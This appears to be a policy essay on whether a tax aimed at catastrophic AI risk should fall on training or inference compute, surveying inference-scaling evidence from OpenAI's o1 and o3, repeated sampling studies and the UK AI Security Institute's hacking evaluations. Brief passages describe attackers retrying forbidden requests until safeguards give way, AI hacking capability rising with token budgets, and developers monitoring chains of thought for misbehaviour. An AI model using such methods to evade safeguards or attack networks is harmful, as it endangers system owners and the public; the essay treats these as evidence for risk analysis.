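# Inference-time scaling and the taxation of AI risk: should a tax fall on training or on use?

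## Training compute, inference compute and taxes on harm

Inference scaling means getting better results from an AI model by letting it do more computing on each task, without changing the model itself. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and people then run it millions of times. Until about 2024, a model's abilities depended mostly on its training. Since then, developers have built models that do markedly better when they use more computing power on a question, so a model's abilities now depend partly on how much its user is willing to pay.

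This complicates a policy idea that lawmakers and economists have begun to discuss, a tax meant to reduce the dangers of AI. The tax base, the quantity on which the government charges the tax, could be the computing used for training or the computing used to run the trained systems. Choosing between them requires knowing how each relates to danger and what developers and users would do to avoid the tax.

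### One model from training to use

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and processing a token means doing arithmetic with many or all of them. This arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations it takes to train a model. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. One Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

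Olmo 3 is a useful example because its maker, the Allen Institute for AI, published the training schedule. Training of the 32-billion-parameter version began with pre-training, in which a model adjusts its parameters to better predict the next token in an enormous body of text. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the main phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens, and pre-training as a whole took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates the training compute of a smaller model with a common rule of thumb, 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The same rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, for Olmo 3's main phase.

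Post-training took about nine more days. The developers first trained the model on examples of good answers and on pairs of better and worse ones. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The final reinforcement learning runs lasted about five days, including at least one lost to unstable training. The whole project took 56 days and cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, all of which the developer spent before the model had any customers.

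Reinforcement learning is awkward to classify for tax purposes because a model has to generate text to attempt a problem, and generating text is inference, the same operation that customers later pay for. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which adapted existing models to Cantonese, reports that a typical reinforcement learning step for the larger model took 889 seconds, of which 770 were spent on generation. The main reinforcement learning stage used 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for all the project's other training. These figures exclude the original pre-training, which was done elsewhere, so the ratio exaggerates the share of reinforcement learning in a model's whole history. In Olmo 3, pre-training still dominated. Reinforcement learning still counts as training compute because it changes the model.

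Developers also spend much of their computing budget on work other than the final training of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final training accounted for about 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. A tax on the FLOP used in the final training of released models would therefore miss most of the computing that developers do to produce them.

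Inference compute is the computing needed to run the trained model. The usual rule of thumb is about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of the training figure, because running the model doesn't involve updating its parameters. For Olmo 3 that is 64 billion FLOP per token. Each token takes very little computing, but the total keeps growing for as long as the model is used. Once users have put about 16.5 trillion tokens through the model, three times what it processed in the main phase of pre-training, running it has taken as much computing as that phase did.

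Business customers generally pay for inference by the token, subscribers pay a flat fee, and the developer covers the cost of free use. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference compute, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Its revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

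### What a reasoning model writes before it answers

The number of tokens needed to answer a question depends heavily on the kind of model. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

Suppose someone asks when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 2 hours and 35 minutes. An older model would answer immediately. A reasoning model might first write: "Two hours after 9:40 is 11:40. Twenty more minutes makes 12:00, and fifteen are left, so 12:15." Then it replies "12:15". Many services hide this chain of thought or show only a summary of it. The reply is a few tokens long and the reasoning is about forty, and a customer who pays by the token normally pays for both.

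A model's reasoning on a hard mathematics or programming problem can run to tens of thousands of tokens. The same model may therefore use thousands of times more compute on one question than on another, with no change in its training.

### Charging for harm

The case for taxing AI training or use comes from an old argument in economics. Suppose a tannery empties its waste into a river and kills fish that people downstream would have caught and sold. The tannery pays for hides and labour but not for the fish, so it makes more leather than it would if the fish were its own. Economists call such an unpaid cost to others an externality. The economist Arthur Pigou set out the problem in 1920, and the remedy associated with him is a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax. If one more barrel of waste destroys $30 worth of fish, the government charges $30 a barrel. The tannery will then produce that barrel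 only if the leather that comes with it is worth more to the tannery than the fish were to the people downstream. The correct rate is the marginal harm, meaning the harm from one more barrel, because the tannery is deciding whether to produce one more barrel.

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) describe three ways a firm can respond to a tax on harm. It can cut back, which for a tannery means making less leather. It can substitute, perhaps by switching to a cleaner process. Or it can pass the cost on, so that leather becomes more expensive and customers buy less of it. Substitution must lower the harm overall, not just move it out of the tax's reach. A tannery that starts dumping its waste in a quarry pays less tax but may poison a well.

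Their own AI example is a tax on the electricity that AI uses. A developer might respond by designing models that use fewer output tokens, replacing some components with more efficient algorithms, or raising prices. Most of a reasoning model's output tokens can be chain of thought, so a developer who wants to save tokens would probably try to shorten that first.

### Why catastrophic risk needs a proxy

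Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI, meaning the risk of severe and irreversible damage from events such as people losing control of AI systems or someone using AI to develop a biological weapon. Developers collect the gains from building the most advanced models, but the risk falls on everyone, including people not yet born, and developers' decisions about scaling and release do not reflect it. Fear and precautions also burden society, even if the disaster never happens.

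Setting the rate is the hard part. An inspector can count the fish killed by pollution, but Faivre and Cen regard the capability of future systems, the probability of disaster and the expected harm as inherently speculative, and rare events are difficult to quantify before they happen. The tax has to be charged before a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage afterwards and there might be nobody left to collect the money. It has to equal the expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the loss. If a training run adds a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the right tax is $10 million. If the chance is one in a hundred thousand, the right tax is $100 million, but nobody knows how to tell the two cases apart.

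So the tax has to fall on a proxy, something countable that stands in for the risk. A good proxy has to pass three tests:

1. It rises with the risk.
2. Someone other than the taxpayer can measure or check it.
3. Avoiding it also reduces the risk.

The third is easy to overlook, because a proxy can track a harm well until the government taxes the proxy. Suppose the government taxed tanneries by their number of waste pipes. Pipes are easy to count, and the dirtiest tanneries probably have the most. But the owners would replace five narrow pipes with one wide one, and the waste would kill as many fish as before.

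Faivre and Cen call cutoffs based on training compute or parameter count brittle, expect firms to restructure around them, and suggest that taxes on excess profits may suit the risks of large models better. A profits tax avoids arguments about what to count, but it gives a developer no reason to choose the safer of two equally profitable projects, and they accept that it does not price particular harms at the margin. They also worry that firms may treat any tax as a fee for continuing as before, which is worst where the damage is irreversible. That seems right, and a system that is too dangerous to build at any price should be prohibited rather than taxed.

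They also offer a rule for where in the chain a tax should fall. A charge close to the customer makes sense when harm grows with use and customers have safer alternatives, while a charge on production makes sense when production is itself harmful and the damage is hard to reverse. Catastrophic AI risk fits both descriptions, which is a large part of why the choice between training and use is difficult. A customer can use a finished model in an attack, and a developer can lose control of a model it has never sold.

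### Training compute as the first candidate

Heim and Koessler wanted a way for regulators to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Although they weren't designing a tax, their reasons for choosing training compute closely match the three tests. On the first, they point to scaling laws, the regular pattern in which models trained with more compute make smaller errors in prediction. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goals. On measurement, a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a company that rents out the chips can verify it without learning trade secrets. A developer that trains with less compute will generally end up with a weaker model, as the third test requires.

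Legislators found this persuasive enough to write training-compute thresholds into the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. Moving from a threshold to a tax would be a small change. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists the number of FLOP each company uses as a possible base for a Pigouvian tax, although the paper is about wasted energy, not catastrophe.

But a tax needs a more accurate proxy for risk than a threshold does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, because compute is only a rough indicator of capability, which is only a rough indicator of danger. A regulator who uses compute as a first filter can tolerate this inaccuracy, since closer testing will clear the harmless models. A plain tax on FLOP includes no further testing, so the developer of a harmless model pays as much as the developer of a dangerous one trained with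 the same compute.

Another difficulty is that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient, as Gordon and Patel note in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*. Heim and Koessler treated efficiency gains as gradual progress in the field, not as a way to dodge the rules, which was reasonable when the rules mainly required notices and evaluations. A tax on every FLOP would give developers one more reason to seek such gains, even though a model that reaches the same capability with half the FLOP is no safer.

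Inference scaling opens a wider gap. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports estimates that using ten times more inference compute on a task often improves performance as much as using three to ten times more pre-training compute. On that basis, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of Olmo 3's main run, might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it had 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Ord acknowledges that many techniques available in early 2025 stopped helping well short of that increase, though developers were quickly raising the limit. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the main threshold regimes places any obligation on inference. A developer facing a tax on training could train a smaller model, let customers run it for longer, and pay less tax on a system that is just as dangerous.

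The first question is whether inference compute would pass the three tests better than training compute does. Several 2026 proposals would tax use, either per token or as a share of the token bill, though mostly for reasons other than AI risk.

The second question is whether a tax on use would also discourage reasoning that makes models safer. Developers use long chains of thought to make models more capable, but also to have them consider the rules before they act, and they read those chains for signs of misbehaviour. A tax on every token would fall on that reasoning too. If developers responded by cutting it, the tax could make dangerous uses more expensive but also leave models worse behaved and harder to oversee.

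## OpenAI's o1 and o3: how a trained model gains from more computing

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. The left chart shows that accuracy rises as OpenAI uses more compute for reinforcement learning, and the right chart shows that it also rises as the model uses more compute on each question.

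The right-hand chart matters most for a tax. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, estimates that accuracy rises from about 20% to about 80% as inference compute grows a hundredfold. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, so the hundredfold figure is an outside estimate. If it is right, a regulator who looked only at training compute would have recorded the same figure whether the system answered 20% or 80% of the questions correctly.

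OpenAI also tried running o1 many times on the same question. With one attempt per question, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 exam on average. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised that to 83%, and using a separate scoring model to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. GPT-4o, an older model without this training, solved 12%.

### A thousand attempts at one puzzle

OpenAI previewed a successor, o3, on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a competition based on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o had managed 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for 100 unpublished puzzles at two levels of compute:

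| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Dividing tokens by attempts gives about 56,000 in both columns, so in the expensive run o3 made about 170 times as many attempts, each about as long as before. That cut the share of puzzles it got wrong from 24.3% to 12.5%. A person would have solved a puzzle for about $5.

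The dollar figures are less reliable than the token counts, because ARC Prize later recalculated them at $80 per million tokens, the price of another OpenAI model. Inference compute also may not explain the whole result, because OpenAI had trained this o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. ARC Prize also argued that no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to these scores. The o3 that customers received in April 2025 was a different model, and The Decoder reported that it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting.

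Reasoning models have since become standard among leading models. All the models that Epoch AI lists as setting records on its capability index from March 2025 to March 2026 are reasoning models. Customers can often choose how much thinking they buy. In an interview outlined by thetranscriptdesk in *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, the OpenAI researcher discusses two versions of GPT-5.5, Thinking and Pro. Pro uses more inference compute and answers more slowly, but its answers are more likely to be correct. The newest models also work for hours on a single job. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

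### Longer chains and repeated attempts

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model write a longer chain of thought. Each token it writes is added to the input for the next, so the model can store an intermediate result, detect a mistake or abandon an approach. OpenAI says o1 learned to do these things through reinforcement learning.

Letting a model work longer can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, trained a Google model to revise its own solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they let it keep revising, about 38% of its correct answers became wrong at the next revision. They got better results by keeping every version and choosing among them afterwards.

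The alternative is to start again from scratch many times. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 2%, one attempt will very likely fail. Without any change to the model, ten attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

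Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested this on software faults from real projects. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt each. With 250 attempts, at least one of its fixes worked for 56%, while the best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6%, while one attempt per fault with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24%.

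But extra attempts don't help if *p* is zero. Brown and colleagues also tested a family of small models called Pythia on programming contest problems, and none solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

Long chains and repeated attempts also differ in token use, which matters if a government taxes tokens. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) compared one long chain of reasoning with a vote over many shorter attempts by the same model. The long chain needed fewer tokens for a given accuracy, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the attempts ran in parallel. A tax per token would therefore favour the long chain, at least where customers don't mind waiting.

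### Recognising the right answer

A hundred attempts with *p* = 2% produce about two correct answers and 98 wrong ones, so they are useful only if someone can tell which answers are correct.

Recognizing a correct answer is often easy in programming, where tests can check the program, and in formal mathematics, where a proof checker can check the proof. It is harder for ordinary mathematics problems. Brown and colleagues had a small Llama model attempt such problems up to 10,000 times each. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried to pick the correct answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the share of problems for which the best method picked a correct answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

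Voting stops helping because extra votes only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. Voting removes occasional slips when that answer is right, as it usually was for o1 on AIME, but it doesn't correct a mistake the model tends to repeat.

OpenAI's programming results show how much a model can gain from having its answers checked. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs, used tests and a scoring model to choose 50, and earned 213 points. Choosing 50 at random would have earned 156 on average. When OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362, above the gold medal threshold. The system didn't need to select among its candidates in that case, because the contest's judging checked them.

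This matters for risk because people attempting some harmful tasks can easily tell whether they succeeded. Someone breaking into a computer generally finds out whether the attempt worked, and the UK AI Security Institute has measured how much such attacks benefit from larger computing budgets. People can also try repeatedly to get past a model's safeguards. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, a 2025 paper on repeated sampling, notes that as attackers try more variations of a forbidden request, their success rate rises in much the same mathematical pattern as that of models making repeated attempts at a problem.

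### Search and long agent runs

A checker can also guide a solution while the model is still working on it. In the search methods Snell and colleagues studied, the model proposes several possible next steps, a second model estimates how likely each is to lead to a correct answer, and the system continues from the most promising. This avoids completing many solutions that went wrong early. Snell and colleagues found that choosing the method to suit the question's difficulty could match the results of generating many independent attempts and picking the best, with about a quarter of the compute. ARC Prize guessed that o3 did something similar, but OpenAI hadn't disclosed enough to confirm it.

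In an agent run, the model also interacts with the outside world. It edits a file, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, perhaps for hours. Each of the 250 attempts in Brown and colleagues' software experiment was a separate run of this kind. Newer systems also delegate parts of a job to subagents, which are further model runs. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a reviewer of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra who found that it could manage many subagents. Two hours into building a game level, though, it stopped to ask the reviewer an incomprehensible question about file names.

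Combining these methods multiplies the computing used. A system can run several agents, each making repeated attempts with a long chain of thought. A tax on total tokens would apply to all of that computing however the user divided the work, while a limit on the length of a single answer would miss most of it.

### What a straight line costs

The compute axis of the o1 chart is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same number. On Ord's reading, accuracy rises by about 30 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. If a question costs 10 cents at 20% accuracy, it costs $1 at 50% and $10 at 80%.

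Such a pattern can arise from repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a test, and a 0.01% chance for each problem in the other half. A hundred attempts solve nearly all the easier half and 1% of the harder half, for an average of about 50%. It takes 10,000 attempts to raise the average to 82%. Real tests contain problems of many difficulties, so multiplying the budget again lets the model solve another group of harder problems. The line can't stay straight forever, since accuracy stops at 100%, and Ord takes the published points to be the middle of an S-shaped curve.

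By the same arithmetic, a modest tax on use would reduce accuracy only slightly. If a customer has a fixed budget per question and the model gains 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 10% tax reduces the compute the customer can afford by 9% and accuracy by only 1.2 points. Doubling the price lowers accuracy by 9 points. The tax would have to make tokens ten times as expensive to lower accuracy from 80% to 50%. The o3 puzzle scores imply an even weaker effect, because they rose by only about 5 points per tenfold increase. A modest tax might still persuade people to run fewer tasks, but it would do little to keep a dangerous capability from someone determined to pay for it.

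### Exchanging training for inference

The standard estimates of how far developers could escape a tax on training by using more inference come from Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, which Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson wrote in 2023, before the first reasoning models. They studied techniques including repeated attempts, search in a board game and changes in model size, and estimated how much extra inference would preserve performance after a cut in training compute:

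| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute per task | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many possible attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The last row is alarming, but it is also the least certain. It is based on programming and formal proofs, and Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated the trend over twice the range of their data. They expected few economically important tasks to fall into this category, but named hacking as a possible example. When a system could submit only a few of its attempts, the gains from extra computing levelled off once they had made up for about a tenfold difference in training.

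Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that developers could also make the opposite trade, cutting inference compute at least tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more training compute. One way is to train a smaller model on more text. A tax on inference alone would encourage this, because the developer would pay less tax per answer. The resulting model might be just as capable, and cheaper to misuse.

Which direction pays depends on how much people will use the model. Snell and colleagues compared a small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters, giving both the same total compute for training and use. The small model could spend what it saved in training on its answers. If the larger model has *M* times the parameters, and *R* is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number read in pre-training, the small model can use

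*M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*

times its ordinary inference compute. The 3 reflects training's threefold cost per token. With *M* = 14 and light use, *R* = 0.16, the small model gets about 258 times its usual compute for each answer. With heavy use, *R* = 22, it gets only about 16 times.

With light use, the small model generally did better on easy and intermediate questions. With heavy use, or on hard questions, the larger model was usually the better use of compute, and on the very hardest questions extra inference did almost nothing. Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not interchangeable one for one. Their model was not trained as o1 was, so the exact crossover points are dated, but their way of comparing the two kinds of compute still holds. Inference is an attractive substitute for training when someone has only a few valuable tasks, such as a developer using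 its best model internally or a criminal planning one attack. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) raises a similar worry about stolen models, since a thief who needs only a few good answers can spend heavily on each.

More recent data suggest a similar rate of exchange between training and inference. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published scores from models with different amounts of training. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, but the token counts differ by about 14-fold. The difference in inference FLOP is probably smaller still, because models with less training tend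 to have fewer parameters and do less arithmetic per token.

Scores levelled off at some number of tokens in every half-year Ruiloba Portilla examined, and models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. This is evidence against the possibility Ord raised, that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁷ if run for long enough. The evidence isn't conclusive, because models with more training may also be newer and better designed. The useful token budget has also grown over time on most of the tests, so next year's models may keep improving past the point where today's level off.

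### How much of the recent progress is inference?

Ord makes the stronger claim that most of the improvement from reasoning models comes from the extra tokens they use, not from better thinking per token. He tests this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* by comparing a reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the model he assumes it was built from, the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5.

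Ord plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used and drew a line through them. The older model fell slightly below the line. The vertical gap at the older model's token count is the improvement from reinforcement learning without any extra tokens. The rest of the improvement comes from moving up the line as the reasoning model uses more tokens. On the hardest problems in a mathematics test called MATH, the gap was 6 points and the rest was 28, so Ord attributed 82% of the gain to inference. The reasoning model used up to 30 times as many tokens as the older model to achieve that gain. Inference accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond (15 points out of 24) and 92% on a mock version of AIME (45 out of 49).

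Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had earlier attributed the gains equally to training and inference. It compared Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking on and off, and counted everything the model gained with thinking off as the effect of training. But even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5. Ord's method attributes the benefit of those tokens to inference, which seems right if the question is what users have to pay for.

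It is less persuasive as an account of what caused the improvement. The older model had not learned to make good use of a chain 30 times as long, and Ord credits reinforcement learning with making the longer chains possible. The 82% would disappear without the extra tokens, but much of it would probably disappear without the extra training too. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, from one company, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed that one was built from the other. Ord's results support taxing inference, because it is a large part of what makes these models capable, but they don't show that training no longer matters.

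Ord expects the balance to shift further towards inference. In the o1 charts, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from about 33% to 66%, half the slope of the inference line. At that rate, matching the effect of 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. That was affordable while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training, but Ord argues that it soon won't be. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer outputs bring much of the benefit, but considers the 10,000 figure uncertain because it comes from a few points on charts without numbers, and better training methods could make the reinforcement learning line steeper.

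Token use is also rising because models now take on bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that jobs that would take a person longer need more tokens, even if the model is no less efficient. A LessWrong analysis, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting ...*, found that on tasks of the length at which leading models succeed half the time, the models cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and that share had not risen as the models improved. This addresses the fear that AI will become too expensive to use more than it addresses Ord's decomposition, which compared two models on the same questions.

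The number of tokens needed for a fixed task can also fall quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that result with about 5 million tokens. Each token cost more, so the bill fell only to about a third. For the same performance eight months later, a flat tax per token would have raised almost 90% less, and a percentage tax on the bill about two thirds less.

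## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests: how danger rises with the token budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, has measured on hacking tasks the same inference scaling that OpenAI's charts showed on school mathematics and coloured puzzles. A better score at hacking is a much stronger sign that a system is more dangerous. AISI gives models simulated computers and networks to break into and varies the number of tokens they may use. Its results are therefore some of the best evidence on whether inference compute rises with risk, as a good tax base should.

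### Fifty million tokens per attempt

Testers usually stop a model after a fixed number of tokens or steps to keep the test affordable. Until late 2025, raising that limit added to the cost but made little difference to hacking scores, because most models got stuck early. They lost track of what they had tried or couldn't recover from a mistake.

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a company that runs its own hacking tests on AI models, reported that this had changed. Each tested models released through November 2025 on part of its private collection of tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's software condensed the earlier part of a long run so the model could continue.

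AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did. A run at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per run.

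Because each doubling of the token budget brings equal gains, going from 25 million tokens to 50 million helps about as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, although it takes ten times as many extra tokens. On these tasks the 40-millionth token adds less than the 4-millionth, so a flat tax per token can't match the marginal harm of both.

AISI and Irregular also looked at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. With a very small budget this is high, because almost nothing works. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. A tax proportional to the bill would raise the cost per success by the same percentage at every budget, so the budget with the lowest cost per success would stay the same. The tax might make an attacker decide that the attack was no longer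 worth the money, but it would give them no reason to switch to shorter runs.

AISI said its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to give precise success rates. It also couldn't say how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the software that ran them.

### Where extra tokens help and where they don't

AISI's researchers then tried the same thing outside hacking. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public tests. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit many answers within an attempt. Averaged over the six models, these were the gains from going beyond the budgets that other evaluators normally allow:

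| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (jobs done by typing commands) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
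| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the comparison starts from the usual budgets, which are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models barely improved even with more than 600 times the usual budget.

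AISI's explanation, which also applied to repeated attempts, is that extra tokens help little when a model can't check its own work. McFadyen and colleagues tested part of this directly. In half the attempts they told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other half they told it only that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model keep submitting answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, however, feedback made no statistically significant difference, perhaps because a model with programming tools can already check much of its own work.

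Hackers usually get this kind of feedback, as did the models in AISI's hacking tests. Someone designing a biological weapon would have to wait for slow laboratory experiments, so the hacking results probably overstate how much extra tokens would help there. A tax on every token would apply the same rate to a long answer to a medical question as to a long attempt to break into a network, even though the long medical answer shows no more capability than a short one.

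McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's results for ten models, dating from April 2025 to April 2026, on 71 hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run. In almost every pair of models, the newer one gained more from a tenfold increase in tokens. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the correlation implies that this held for 12 of the 15 possible pairs, and on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench for about half, as would be expected by chance. Newer models' advantage in using extra tokens was therefore clearest in hacking, the most worrying of these subjects.

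The newer models needed fewer tokens for tasks that older ones could also solve. For a hacking task of average difficulty, the paper's regression implies that the newest model used about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. A flat token tax on the same task would fall in proportion, as it would have on FrontierMath.

On all five public tests, newer models also tended to gain less than older ones when the researchers split a fixed budget among ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse that way than with one long run. A limit on the length of a single run would hold back newer models more than older ones.

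### Two models and two budgets

AISI measures hacking ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a human expert, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI estimated in February 2026 that, at this budget, the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

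AISI later estimated horizons at 50 million tokens as well:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Older: one recent leading model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Newer: the current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

The older model has a horizon of 40 minutes at the small budget. Switching to the newer model adds 80 minutes, and giving the older model the large budget adds 200. If the two effects added up, the newer model with the large budget would have a horizon of 40 + 80 + 200 = 320 minutes, or a little over 5 hours. Its horizon is about 14 hours, which is much closer to the result of multiplying the effects. The newer model triples the horizon and the larger budget multiplies it by six, which gives 40 minutes × 3 × 6 = 12 hours.

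Better training and more inference therefore roughly multiply each other's effect. One way to write this is

*H* = *A* × *B*^*α*,

where *H* is the horizon, *B* is the token budget, *A* depends on the model, and *α* measures how quickly the horizon grows with the budget. A twentyfold increase in *B* multiplied the older model's horizon by 6 and the newer one's by 7, so *α* is log 6 / log 20 ≈ 0.60 for the older model and log 7 / log 20 ≈ 0.65 for the newer. Doubling the budget lengthens the horizon by a little over half in both cases. The newer model may benefit slightly more even in proportion, but two rounded figures per model can't establish that.

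Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one raises the payoff from the other. Training and inference are complements, even though the earlier evidence showed developers exchanging one for the other. Similarly, a narrow rectangle can match the area of a wide one by being taller, yet an extra metre of height adds more area to the wide one.

The table also shows that a larger token budget can make up for using an older model. With 50 million tokens, the older model has a horizon of 4 hours, twice that of the newer model with 2.5 million. By the formula, the older model needs about six times as many tokens, or roughly 16 million, to match the newer one at 2.5 million. Matching it at 50 million would take about eight times as many, or 400 million, and the older model might not keep improving that far.

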